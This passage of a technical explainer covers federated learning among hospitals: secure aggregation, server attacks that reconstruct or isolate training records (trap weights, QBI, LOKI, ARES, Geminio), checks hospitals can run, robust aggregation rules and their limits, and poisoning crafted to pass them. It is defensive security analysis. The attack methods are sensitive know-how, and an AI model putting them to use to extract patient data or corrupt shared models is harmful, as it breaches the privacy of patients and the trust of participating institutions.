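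The hospitals can agree on their masks through the server without revealing them to it. In Diffie-Hellman key agreement, everybody knows a prime number and a base, here 11 and 2. B chooses the secret 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. C chooses the secret 4 and publishes 5, the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11. B then computes 5³ = 125 and C computes 8⁴ = 4,096. Both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, and this is their shared number. The server receives only 8 and 5. It could find these small secrets by trial and error, but that would be infeasible with numbers of realistic size. Each pair of hospitals then uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch its shared number into masks for all the entries, so the hospitals exchange only short keys.

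### Hospitals that drop out

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server has 18 + 8 = 26, which includes 14 from C's uncancelled masks. To prepare for this, each hospital uses Shamir secret sharing to split its secret key into shares for the others. C's key is 4, so it might choose a line with height 4 at zero and a random slope, say 3. It then gives A the line's height at one (7) and B the height at two (10). The two shares together determine the line and therefore the key, but either one alone is consistent with any key. The server collects both shares, recomputes C's masks and subtracts 14, leaving 12, the correct sum for A and B.

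However, C may only have been slow. If its −5 arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can work out that C's update is 9. Each hospital therefore also adds a private mask and gives the others shares of it. If C's private mask is 6, C sends 1, and a server that knows its other two masks gets 15 instead of 9. The server may ask for shares of a hospital's key if that hospital dropped out, or of its private mask if it delivered, but honest hospitals never reveal both for the same hospital.

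*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes this safeguard as depending on a server that reports dropouts honestly and consistently. A dishonest server could tell some hospitals that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't, and so collect both kinds of share. Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 protocol handles this case with an extra round in which the hospitals sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures.

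Dropouts slow secure aggregation in large groups. With 500 clients sending 100,000 numbers each, a 30% dropout rate raised the server's computing time from 2 seconds to 143. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which participants send recovery messages one at a time until the server has enough, instead of always preparing for the worst case. Ten hospitals with permanent connections need this scheme much less.

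### What the proofs cover

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Bonawitz and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious server learns nothing beyond the sum of the remaining updates, even if some participants help it, provided there are fewer of them than the number of shares needed to rebuild a key. They show that someone who knew only that sum could have produced messages indistinguishable from the ones the server and its helpers saw.

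In a small group, the sum of the remaining updates may reveal a lot about each one. If B and C collude with the server, only A remains, and they can recover A's update by subtracting their masks from A's message (18 − 3 − 10 = 5) or their own updates from the total (21 − 7 − 9 = 5). The theorem still holds, because they have learned only the sum of the remaining updates, which here is A's update alone. No protocol that reveals the total can prevent colluding clients from subtracting their own updates from it.

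If the server may break the rules, the proof also requires

2t > n + c

where n is the number of hospitals, c the number of colluders and t the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret. With ten hospitals and t = 7, the protocol survives three dropouts and three colluders, and every sum includes at least four honest updates. Hospitals rarely drop out, so a consortium might prefer t = 9. That tolerates seven colluders but only one dropout, and the sum may then include as few as two honest updates.

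The hospitals must also be able to reliably verify one another's public keys. Otherwise the server can impersonate all the others to one hospital, collect that hospital's shares and recover its update. Verification is hard to arrange for phones but easy for ten hospitals that sign a contract together. The protocol doesn't check whether a hospital computed its update honestly, and it makes this harder for the server to check because it hides individual updates.

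### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute with numbers it cannot read. In an additive scheme such as Paillier's, the server can combine encryptions of 5, 7 and 9 into an encryption of 21 without the decryption key. If only the hospitals hold the key, the server cannot read even the sum.

But if all the hospitals hold the same key, any hospital that intercepts another's update can decrypt it. Zhao (2022), in *Secure Aggregation of Semi-Honest Clients and Servers in Federated Learning*, points out that the usual approach relies on honest clients who cannot obtain one another's encrypted models. A server that colludes with one hospital breaks that assumption. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) describes earlier work that combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, so that no trusted outsider is needed to issue the keys. Bonawitz and colleagues considered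 schemes such as Paillier's very computationally demanding, though that matters more on a phone than in a hospital's data centre.

### What the sum still reveals

In cross-silo federated learning, participants such as hospitals can learn the sum of their updates even if the server doesn't, because each receives the new shared model and can subtract the old one. If there are only two hospitals, each can then subtract its own update to find the other's, so secure aggregation doesn't protect them from each other.

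In a larger group, attacks on batches still apply, because the sum is like an update from one big hospital. If ten hospitals each take one step on 50 scans, their combined gradient is that of a batch of 500. By Guo and colleagues' bound, a batch ten times as large raises the limit on the reconstruction error by a factor of only about 3.2. If only one record in the group activates some neuron, the server can still recover that record exactly by division. The server would not know which hospital the record came from unless its contents revealed this, as a rare tumour treated at only one centre might.

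Several rounds together can reveal more than a single round. If the sum is 21 with all three hospitals and 12 in the next round without C, then C's update was probably about 9. This is only an estimate because the shared model changed between the rounds. A malicious server could make it exact by sending the same model twice and pretending that C had dropped out the second time. If A and B compute their gradients on all their data, they return the same updates both times, and the difference between the sums is exactly C's update. The proofs don't rule this out, because each run of the protocol still reveals only its own sum. The hospitals could refuse to train on the same model twice, or discard any round in which a member is missing.

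### Separating the records and the hospitals again

Averaging over a batch normally hides each record among the others, and secure aggregation also hides each hospital among the other hospitals. A malicious server can undo both protections by choosing the model's weights.

Several attacks separate the records in a batch. In *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl and colleagues, 2022), the server inserts a fully connected layer at the front of the network. Its neurons switch on at different thresholds, which divides the records into slices, as in Diana and colleagues' attack. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) uses "trap weights", which keep each neuron off for most records, so that some neurons respond to only one record. In image networks, the server sets the convolutional layers to pass the picture through unchanged.

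Nowak, Bott and colleagues (2024), in *QBI*, replaced the trial and error behind trap weights with a calculation. Quantile-based initialisation leaves the weights random and sets the biases so that each neuron responds to an average of one record per batch. In a batch of B records, the probability that exactly one of them activates a given neuron is then

(1 − 1/B)^(B − 1)

The chance that exactly one record activates a given neuron is 38% for a batch of 20 and never falls below about 37%, so with enough neurons most records will activate at least one that no other record does. The calculation assumes that inputs are normally distributed, which real images are not, but the attack still worked well on them. With 1,000 neurons, it recovered exact copies of 96.6% of the photographs in batches of 20 and 42.7% in batches of 200, compared with 59.5% and 28.8% for trap weights. Pooling or dropout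 before the altered layer prevents the attack from recovering exact copies.

Other attacks isolate individual hospitals' updates. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2022) describes a server that sends different models to different participants. Suppose B and C receive a model in which a layer of ReLU neurons never switches on. Their gradients for the weights before that layer are zero whatever their data, so the sum for those weights contains only A's 5. In *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the server gives each client its own set of image filters, which puts the clients' gradients in different places. The sum is then something like (5, 0, 0) + (0, 7, 0) + (0, 0, 9) = (5, 7, 9), which reveals each client's update even though the cryptography worked correctly.

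### ARES

An extra layer is easy to notice because the participants normally agree on the architecture in advance. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed *ARES* to work without one. The server changes only weights and biases, but does so almost throughout the network. In an image network, it gives the first convolutional layer random filters and makes the later ones pass their input through. It then gives every neuron in a fully connected layer the same weights but a different bias.

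As usual in an image network, division recovers only the features h that enter the fully connected layer, and ReLU has erased about half of the information about the picture. ARES fills the gap by assuming that the picture is a mixture of a few wave patterns, the same idea that JPEG compression uses. It searches for the strengths α of those waves that minimise

‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μ(Aα + b)‖₂

The first term adds up the absolute values of the strengths, which favours mixtures of few waves. The second term measures how badly the mixture fits the features. In it, A describes how each wave would appear in the features, b is the bias, and μ corrects for the average effect of ReLU.

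Gong and colleagues tested ARES on small four-layer networks. With no defence and batches of 32, it scored 104.9 dB on ImageNet photographs, meaning the copies were practically exact, while Geiping and colleagues' attack scored 11.5 dB. On photographs of skin lesions, ARES scored 120.9 dB, falling to 37.7 dB with batches of 256. The results for the convolutional network under defence were as follows.

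| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | About 5 times the PSNR of Fowl and colleagues' attack, falling as the client uses fewer bits |
| Sparsification | About 3 times the PSNR of the same attack, falling as the client keeps fewer entries |
| Laplace noise, ε = 10 | About 20 dB |
| Secure aggregation, ten clients | 53.7 dB for 320 images in total, 51.9 dB for 640 |

The ratios are hard to interpret because PSNR is logarithmic, so five times the PSNR does not mean a fifth of the error. At 20 dB, the typical error is a tenth of the brightness range, which would usually leave a picture noisy but recognisable.

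The noise result conflicts with Balle and colleagues' theorem, which holds for any model the server might send. At ε = 10, the theorem limits an attacker's chance of success to about 22,000 times that of a blind guess, and a blind guess would almost never come that close to an arbitrary photograph. The noise was therefore probably weaker than a true record-level ε of 10 requires. Gong and colleagues describe clients that clip the gradient to a maximum length and then add noise, but Laplace noise has to be scaled to the sum of the entries' absolute values, which can be far larger than the length when a model has many weights. The experiment shows that this amount of noise was not enough, but it doesn't show that differential privacy failed.

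In the secure aggregation test, the server used LOKI's method and sent each client a different model. Gong and colleagues give an example of three filters per client, so ten clients would need 30, but the convolutional layers in their listed network have only 12 and 24. They must have used a wider network or fewer filters per client. A server that widened an agreed network would be changing the architecture after all.

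### Geminio

*Geminio* (Shan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lets a malicious server choose which records to steal by describing them in words, for example "any weapon?". A vision-language model, which measures how well a picture matches a text, scores a collection of public images against the description. The server then trains an altered model to have a large error on matching images and a small one on the rest. Images with larger errors produce larger gradients, so the matching images dominate the victim's update, and ordinary gradient matching can reconstruct them. The server sends the altered model only to the victim and the real one to the other clients.

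In batches of 256, Geminio isolated 65% of the images that matched the description, and 66% of the images it isolated were matches. An image counted as isolated if its gradient dominated the batch, which is necessary for reconstruction but does not prove that it happened. Removing 95% of the gradient's entries hardly affected the quality of the reconstructions, while removing 99% nearly destroyed them. Geminio uses the victim's individual update, so secure aggregation would obstruct it unless the server also suppressed the other clients' updates.

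### How conspicuous the altered models are

Some of the evidence supports Du and colleagues' view that participants could detect such models. Shan and colleagues found that the largest weight was 0.35 in a clean model, but 1,000 and 2,773 in the models from two earlier attacks. ARES gives every neuron in a layer identical weights, which ordinary training would almost never produce. Gong and colleagues tested five defences, none of which involved inspecting the weights.

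Geminio's largest weight was only 1.64, which is nearly five times the clean value, but Shan and colleagues consider the two too close for a threshold to detect the attack. They also dismiss comparisons with earlier models, because a server can pick victims that have never taken part before. That objection is weak for a hospital that receives a model every round and so has earlier ones to compare. A client could instead look for records with unusually large errors, but Shan and colleagues trained an adaptive version of Geminio that suppresses these errors.

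Quantile-based initialisation leaves the weights looking random, though Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that a client might notice the shifted biases. The client might also notice that single records dominate parts of its gradient. The attack in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this second kind of detection by separating the records in a hidden representation that the client doesn't know. Preparing the attack took 14 days of training on a high-end graphics processor, and the reconstructed records were good but not exact.

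Nowak and colleagues also propose a defence that a hospital can run itself. It counts how many records activate each neuron and prunes the gradient heavily where the count is below 16. This reduced the share of exactly recoverable records to zero. However, attacks that use stepped thresholds should partly evade it. If one neuron responds to 17 records and its neighbour to the same 17 plus one more, the defence leaves both gradients unchanged, and the difference between them still isolates the extra record.

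### Checks that a hospital can run

| Check | What it can catch | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a digital fingerprint of the model with the other hospitals | Different models for different hospitals, as in LOKI and Geminio | One altered model sent to everybody |
| Generate the starting weights from a random seed that the hospitals choose together | A doctored first model | Changes in later rounds |
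| Recompute each new model from the old model and the sum | Changes in later rounds | A false sum |
| Look for identical rows, pass-through filters, extreme weights and shifted biases | ARES, quantile-based initialisation and cruder attacks | Weights trained to look normal |
| Test the model on the hospital's own held-out records | Models that have suddenly stopped working | Models altered only for certain records |
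| Count the records behind each neuron's gradient | Neurons that isolate one record | Stepped thresholds and hidden representations |

Comparing fingerprints takes little computation, and the hospitals can build the comparison into secure aggregation. If each pair of hospitals feeds the model's fingerprint into the generator that produces its masks, the masks cancel only when both hospitals received the same model. A server that sends different models then gets a meaningless sum.

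The hospitals have the old model, so if they also have the sum, they can do the averaging and update the model themselves instead of accepting a new one from the server. This doesn't require anyone to recognise a suspicious pattern, but the hospitals still need assurance that the sum is genuine. *Setup Once, Secure Always* mentions a scheme that uses auxiliary nodes to make the aggregate verifiable, though it requires more communication. In a consortium, some of the hospitals could perhaps run those nodes.

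## Robust aggregation rules and the limit set by unlike data

Secure aggregation hides every hospital's update, including a dishonest one's, and a single dishonest update can move a plain average to any value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear combination of updates tolerates even one Byzantine client, so reweighting the average does not help.

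Robust aggregation rules limit how far a minority of participants can shift the result. Most give unusual-looking updates less influence, or none. This works when honest updates look alike, but in a cross-silo group the most unusual update may come from an honest cancer centre.

### The rules on one coordinate

Let n be the number of hospitals, f the number of Byzantine clients the server is designed to tolerate, and xᵢ the update from hospital i.

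| Rule | What the server computes |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | For each entry k, median([x₁]ₖ, …, [xₙ]ₖ) |
| Trimmed mean | For each entry, the average of the n − 2f values left after dropping the f largest and the f smallest |
| Geometric median | The vector v that minimises Σᵢ ‖v − xᵢ‖ |
| Krum | The update xᵢ with the smallest score Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², where j runs over its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours |
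| Norm clipping | The average of min(1, C/‖xᵢ‖) · xᵢ |
| Centred clipping | v + the average of min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖) · (xᵢ − v), where v is a guess at the honest average |

Krum returns a single hospital's update, while its variant Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scored ones. *Fall of Empires* (2019) notes that Krum requires n − 2f > 2, where n is the number of hospitals and f the number of attackers among them, so it tolerates at most three attackers in ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives an adapted version that tolerates any minority of attackers, so up to four in ten.

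Two examples show how the rules behave when five hospitals, one of them an attacker, each send an update with a single entry. In the outlier example, the honest hospitals send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the attacker sends −10. In the copycat example, the honest hospitals send −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the attacker sends −2. The mean of the honest hospitals' values is 1 in both examples.

| Rule (f = 1) | Outlier example | Copycat example |
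|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | −2 |
| Norm clipping with C = 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

(For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median.)

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all handle the outlier, but in the copycat example they all do worse than the plain average. Krum returns the attacker's value because two identical updates are each other's nearest neighbours. The server cannot identify the attacker, because the attacker's update is identical to an honest one. If the attacker is one of the two hospitals at −2, the honest mean is 1, but if it is the hospital at 4, the honest mean is −0.5. The server's best option is to return 0.25, halfway between them, and accept an error of up to 0.75.

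These rules can fail even when every participant is honest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of participants whose values alternate between −1 and +1. With 21 participants, the true mean is within 0.05 of zero, yet Krum and both kinds of median return −1 or +1.

A server with some trustworthy data of its own can break the tie. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small, clean root dataset and computes its own update g₀ from it. Each client then gets a trust score based on the angle between its update and the server's:

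tᵢ = max(0, cos(xᵢ, g₀))

The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

Σᵢ tᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖xᵢ‖) · xᵢ / Σᵢ tᵢ

If g₀ is (1, 0) and a hospital sends (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6, so the server shortens the update to (0.6, 0.8) and gives it a weight of 0.6. An update that points away from g₀ gets no weight. *FLTrust* reports that, in tests on six datasets, its models were as good as those from federated averaging without an attack, even when a large fraction of clients were malicious and adapted their attacks to the defence.

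The method depends on the root dataset representing the whole group. A consortium would probably have to take that dataset from one or two members. If those are general hospitals, a specialist clinic whose honest update points the other way gets a score of zero, just as an attacker would.

### How much error is unavoidable

Much of the theory comes from a group at EPFL in Lausanne. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f updates with mean x̄,

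‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where the sum runs over the updates in S. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the updates in S. The server doesn't know which hospitals are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every set that might be the honest one. In the copycat example, the honest variance is 5 and the median's squared error is 1.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose one of five hospitals is an attacker, and four hospitals send 0 while one sends 1. If the attacker sent the 1, the honest updates are identical and their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. If the attacker instead sent a 0, the rule receives the same updates and still returns 0, but the honest mean is now 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, so κ must be at least 1/3, which matches the formula's 1/(5 − 2). For ten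 hospitals, the smallest possible κ is 0.125 with one attacker, 0.33 with two and 0.75 with three.

An error in every round limits how good the final model can be. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the squared length of the average honest gradient at the final model is at least of order

δ · ζ²

where δ is the share of attackers and ζ² bounds the variance of the honest hospitals' gradients. The gradient should be zero at the best model, so this is a floor on the error, and further training does not lower it. The floor disappears if the honest hospitals' data are alike (ζ = 0) or nobody attacks (δ = 0).

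This result uses one number to bound the disagreement between hospitals at every possible setting of the weights, which is unrealistic even for simple models. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with a single weight θ and two participants, one with gradient θ and the other with gradient 0. The variance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. They therefore let the disagreement grow with the average honest gradient ḡ:

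variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

G accounts for the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and B sets how fast disagreement grows with the size of the average gradient. In the two-participant example, the average gradient is θ/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 fit exactly.

Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error once the share of attackers reaches the breakdown point,

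f/n = 1/(2 + B²)

Below the breakdown point, the squared gradient length at the final model can still be as large as

(1/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The familiar rule that a majority must be honest is the case B = 0. For ten hospitals, the formulas give the following.

| B | Breakdown point | Most attackers that ten hospitals can tolerate | Error floor with one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 0.03 G² |
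| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.04 G² |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.06 G² |
| 3 | 1/11 | 0 | No limit on the error |

The proof resembles the copycat example. Suppose that two of ten hospitals pull the model strongly towards one set of weights, two pull equally strongly towards another, and the other six pull only weakly. Either strong pair could be the attackers. The best model lies close to the weights that the honest pair pulls towards, because the other six pull so weakly. The server has to choose a model without knowing which pair is honest, and a large B allows the two possible models to be arbitrarily far apart.

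Allouah and colleagues tested four robust rules on MNIST digits, with ten honest participants who each held images of only one digit and between one and nine attackers who sent gradients with the sign reversed. All four rules failed consistently once attackers made up more than a quarter of the group, and a breakdown point of 1/4 corresponds to B² = 2.

A consortium can't look up its own row in the table, because the condition has to hold at every setting of the weights and many pairs of G and B may satisfy it. The copycat example, with a variance of 5 and an average gradient of 1, fits both G² = 5 with B = 0 and G = 0 with B² = 5. To measure G and B, the server would also have to know which gradients were honest. The breakdown point is a worst case over all problems with a given dissimilarity, so a group with B = 3 may still survive a particular attack, but nobody can guarantee that in advance.

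The one exception is when G = 0, meaning that a single set of weights brings every honest hospital's gradient to zero. This may happen when a network is large enough to fit everyone's data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training then reaches an optimum despite the attackers, provided B is small enough, and they consider G = 0 realistic. It seems less realistic when two hospitals grade the same image differently, because no model can match both grades.

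Model size may also weaken the guarantees. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread of honest updates by their largest variance in any single direction. By that measure, the possible error of the trimmed mean and both medians grows with √d, where d is the number of weights. For 11 million weights, √d is about 3,300. The paper's rule, RandEigen, repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and filters out outliers along it. Its error bound doesn't grow with d.

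This is less of a concern for a small group. Nine honest updates can differ from their mean in at most eight independent directions, so their total variance is at most eight times the largest variance in any one direction. The bounds in *Fixing by Mixing* use the total variance and contain no factor of d. RandEigen's proof assumes that attackers make up less than one-twelfth of the group, which excludes even one attacker among ten hospitals, although the rule also worked in tests with 20% attackers.

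### Reducing the spread before applying a rule

Since the error depends on how much the honest updates vary, several methods reduce that variation first. Some of it comes from training on random batches, and momentum removes much of that. Each hospital sends a running average of its gradients,

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

which with β = 0.9 averages over roughly ten rounds. But no amount of averaging over a hospital's own batches makes a cancer centre's gradient resemble a maternity clinic's.

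Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the hospitals' updates, averages them in small groups called buckets, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Buckets of two halve the bound on the variance, but one attacker spoils a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can double. With ten hospitals in five pairs, one attacker spoils 20% of the inputs instead of 10%. Three attackers have a two-thirds chance of landing in different pairs, which spoils three of the five averages.

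Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing on MNIST with digits divided unevenly. In one test, 20 honest participants trained on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. In another, the digits were balanced and five of 25 participants copied an honest participant's update, as in the copycat example.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets of two | Copying attack | Copying attack, buckets of two |
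|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Without an attack, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned the most common digits at the expense of the rest. In a group of hospitals, the poorly learned classes would be the rare diagnoses. Bucketing recovered much of the lost accuracy, but under the copying attack no robust rule beat the plain average. Centred clipping did well with or without bucketing, although the server has to set the clipping radius τ, and the right value depends on how much the honest updates vary.

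In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues propose an alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the copycat example, the values −2, −2, 0, 2 and 4 become −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1 and 1. The variance of the honest values falls from 5 to 0.56, but their mean also falls from 1 to 0.25. Krum's output improves from −2 to −0.5, while the median's moves from 0 to −0.5, further from the original honest mean of 1.

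One experiment compared mixing with bucketing on MNIST, using 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and strongly skewed data (α = 0.1). The table gives the accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Without attackers, accuracy was 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
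| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing was clearly better in this test, and bucketing made the geometric median worse. The test put bucketing at a disadvantage, because pairing 17 participants gives nine buckets, and four attackers can corrupt four of them. Even with mixing, the best rule lost 19 percentage points.

The theory doesn't explain these gains. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's κ to at most

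8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

which is a great improvement when attackers are a tiny share of a large group. With four attackers among 17, however, the bound is about 2.5 · (κ + 1), which is worse than the original κ. With one attacker among ten hospitals, it promises an improvement only if κ was above 8 to begin with. A small consortium therefore has experimental evidence for mixing but little help from the theorem.

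Clipping updates before applying a robust rule can also help, but a fixed limit is unreliable. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, found that a limit of C = 2 protected against attackers who reversed the sign of their gradients but failed against attackers who trained on false labels. They also proved that clipping at any fixed C breaks (f, κ)-robustness. For example, if every honest hospital sends 5, the honest variance is zero, so the definition requires the server to output exactly 5. The server can't do this if it has clipped those values to 1.

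Their method, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sets the limit afresh in each round. The server ranks the updates by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next one, where

k = ⌊2 · (f/n) · (n − f)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With ten hospitals, the server clips one update if it wants to tolerate one attacker and three if it wants to tolerate two, so in the second case it always clips at least one honest hospital. In exchange, the result can never be longer than the longest honest update.

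ARC was tested on CIFAR-10 images with one attacker among 17 participants and very skewed data (α = 0.075). All the aggregation rules already included nearest-neighbour mixing. Under the worst of five attacks, ARC raised accuracy from 16.0% to 60.0% for the geometric median and from 40.7% to 60.5% for the trimmed mean, compared with 70% when there was no attacker. On MNIST, with ten honest participants, one attacker and α = 0.1, ARC raised accuracy from below 65% to just under 98%. ARC made little difference when the data were only mildly skewed and attackers were few.

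ARC depends on good starting weights. When Allouah and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by five, accuracy fell to about 10% with or without ARC, though training without any attacker did similarly badly. They prove that ARC can raise the breakdown point to 1/2 if the honest gradients are bounded at the start. This is consistent with the earlier limit, which allows for any starting point. But their theorem on how much ARC reduces the error applies only when the share of attackers is within about 0.16% of the old breakdown point. In a group of ten, the share changes in steps of 10%, so it would meet that condition only by coincidence.

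### Testing the rules against several attacks

Results for different rules are hard to compare because researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing the data and attack settings, as P V and colleagues point out in their survey. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test bench, a Python library that includes most of the rules above, bucketing, mixing, both kinds of clipping and a set of standard attacks. In one of its examples, the honest values are 1, 4 and 7, and the attacker sends −4, the honest mean with its sign reversed. The trimmed mean drops −4 and 7 and returns 2.5, well below the honest mean of 4, because it removes an honest value along with the attacker's.

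ByzFL scores a rule by running every attack in the chosen set, recording the model's highest accuracy at any time under each one, and reporting the lowest of these figures. The two EPFL experiments on mixing and ARC use the same kind of score. This scoring prevents a rule from looking good just because it stops one particular attack. For two attacks, the library searches for the strength that pushes the rule's output furthest from the honest mean, so these two attacks are partly adaptive.

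The score can still overstate how well a defence works. A model that reaches 80% in round 50 and collapses by round 100 scores 80%, but a hospital group would need reliable test data to know to stop at round 50. The score also does not cover attacks outside the chosen set, including those designed for a specific rule.

### Privacy hides what the rules compare

Almost all these rules need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. For example, three hospitals that send 5, 7 and 9 produce the same total, 21, as three that send 1, 1 and 19, but the medians are 7 and 1. A server that receives only the total cannot compute the median.

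One compromise, based on bucketing, is for the hospitals to run secure aggregation within small groups and for the server to apply a robust rule to the group totals. Because f attackers may all be in different groups, the server needs at least 2f + 1 groups for the honest ones to outnumber the rest. With ten hospitals and one attacker, that means three groups of three or four. With two attackers, it means five pairs, where each hospital's update is hidden only by its partner's, so a partner that works with the server can expose it. With three attackers, the server needs seven groups, so at least four hospitals would be alone in their groups and the server would see their updates.

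Cryptography can avoid some of this, but it adds computation. Each hospital could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update has a norm of at most C, without revealing anything else about the update. This would enforce norm clipping, but not a rule that compares the hospitals' updates with one another. The hospitals could instead split their updates between two servers that compute the robust rule jointly, which keeps the updates private only as long as the servers don't collude. With ten hospitals, Krum would then need 45 distances between updates, whereas the median would need separate comparisons for each of millions of weights. Comparisons are among the slower operations on hidden numbers.

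Differential privacy leaves the updates visible but adds noise that makes honest ones less alike. Suppose the hospitals in the outlier example add noise with a standard deviation of 3, and their values arrive as 4.2, −1.5, 2.8 and −0.9. An attacker, who need not add noise, can send −3 without standing out. The median of the five values is then −0.9, so the model moves the wrong way.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out what the combination costs when each hospital has m records and protects them from a curious server with record-level DP. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is at least

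d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The first term is the error added by privacy alone, the last is the error added by robustness alone, and the middle term is the extra error from having both. The middle term is smaller than the first by a factor of d/f, which is very large for a model with millions of weights. Both privacy terms fall with the square of m, so they are a hundred times smaller for hospitals with ten times as many records, but more records do not reduce the error caused by unlike data.

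The middle term is this low only if the server uses a suitable rule. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, Allouah and colleagues' upper bound has an extra factor of d in that term, which makes it about f times the first. With two attackers, combining privacy and robustness could then add about twice as much error as privacy alone does.

Their own protocol, SAFE-DSHB, avoids that factor. Each hospital adds Gaussian noise to its gradients and sends a running average. The server searches for the set of n − f updates with the smallest maximum variance in any direction, and averages those updates. With ten hospitals and two possible attackers, it has only 45 subsets to check. With 100 participants and 20 attackers, there would be about 5 × 10²⁰, so an exact search is practical only for small groups.

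For smooth, strongly convex losses, which again leave out deep networks, the protocol's error matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Allouah and colleagues also give an upper bound for smooth losses in general. The proof of the lower bound also requires a very small ε, at most about 0.02 for ten hospitals with 5,000 records each. Most of the experiments on private training used an ε of 1 or more, where the theorem doesn't establish that the extra error is unavoidable.

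The conflict between privacy and robustness also depends on who the hospitals want to hide their data from. If they trust the server and need privacy only for the published model, privacy and robustness help each other, according to earlier work that Allouah and colleagues cite. Both require that no single input has much influence on the result, so a rule that limits a dishonest hospital's influence can also reduce the noise needed for privacy.

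## Poisoning attacks built to pass robust aggregation

A robust aggregation rule has to tolerate differences between honest hospitals, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. In an adaptive poisoning attack, the attacker estimates how much honest updates vary, then sends the most harmful update that still falls within that variation. When the hospitals' data differ more, honest updates vary more, which gives the attacker a wider range of updates to choose from.

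### The early attacks

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published the best-known early example, *A Little Is Enough*, in 2019. If an entry of the honest updates has mean m and standard deviation s, the attacker sends

m − z · s

or m + z · s, with z usually between 0 and 1. Suppose z = 0.5 and the honest hospitals' deviations are independent. Over d entries, a typical honest update lies at a distance of about s√d from the mean, while the attacker's lies at only half that distance. The attacker's update therefore looks more typical than an honest one. Two honest updates have an expected squared distance of 2ds², but the attacker's update and an honest one have only 1.25ds². Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, will tend to pick the attacker's. The shift looks small, but the attacker can repeat it in the same direction every round, while random differences between honest updates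 partly cancel.

In practice the attack is often weak. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested it on MNIST digits with 20 attackers among 100 clients. The attack lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the aggregation rule.

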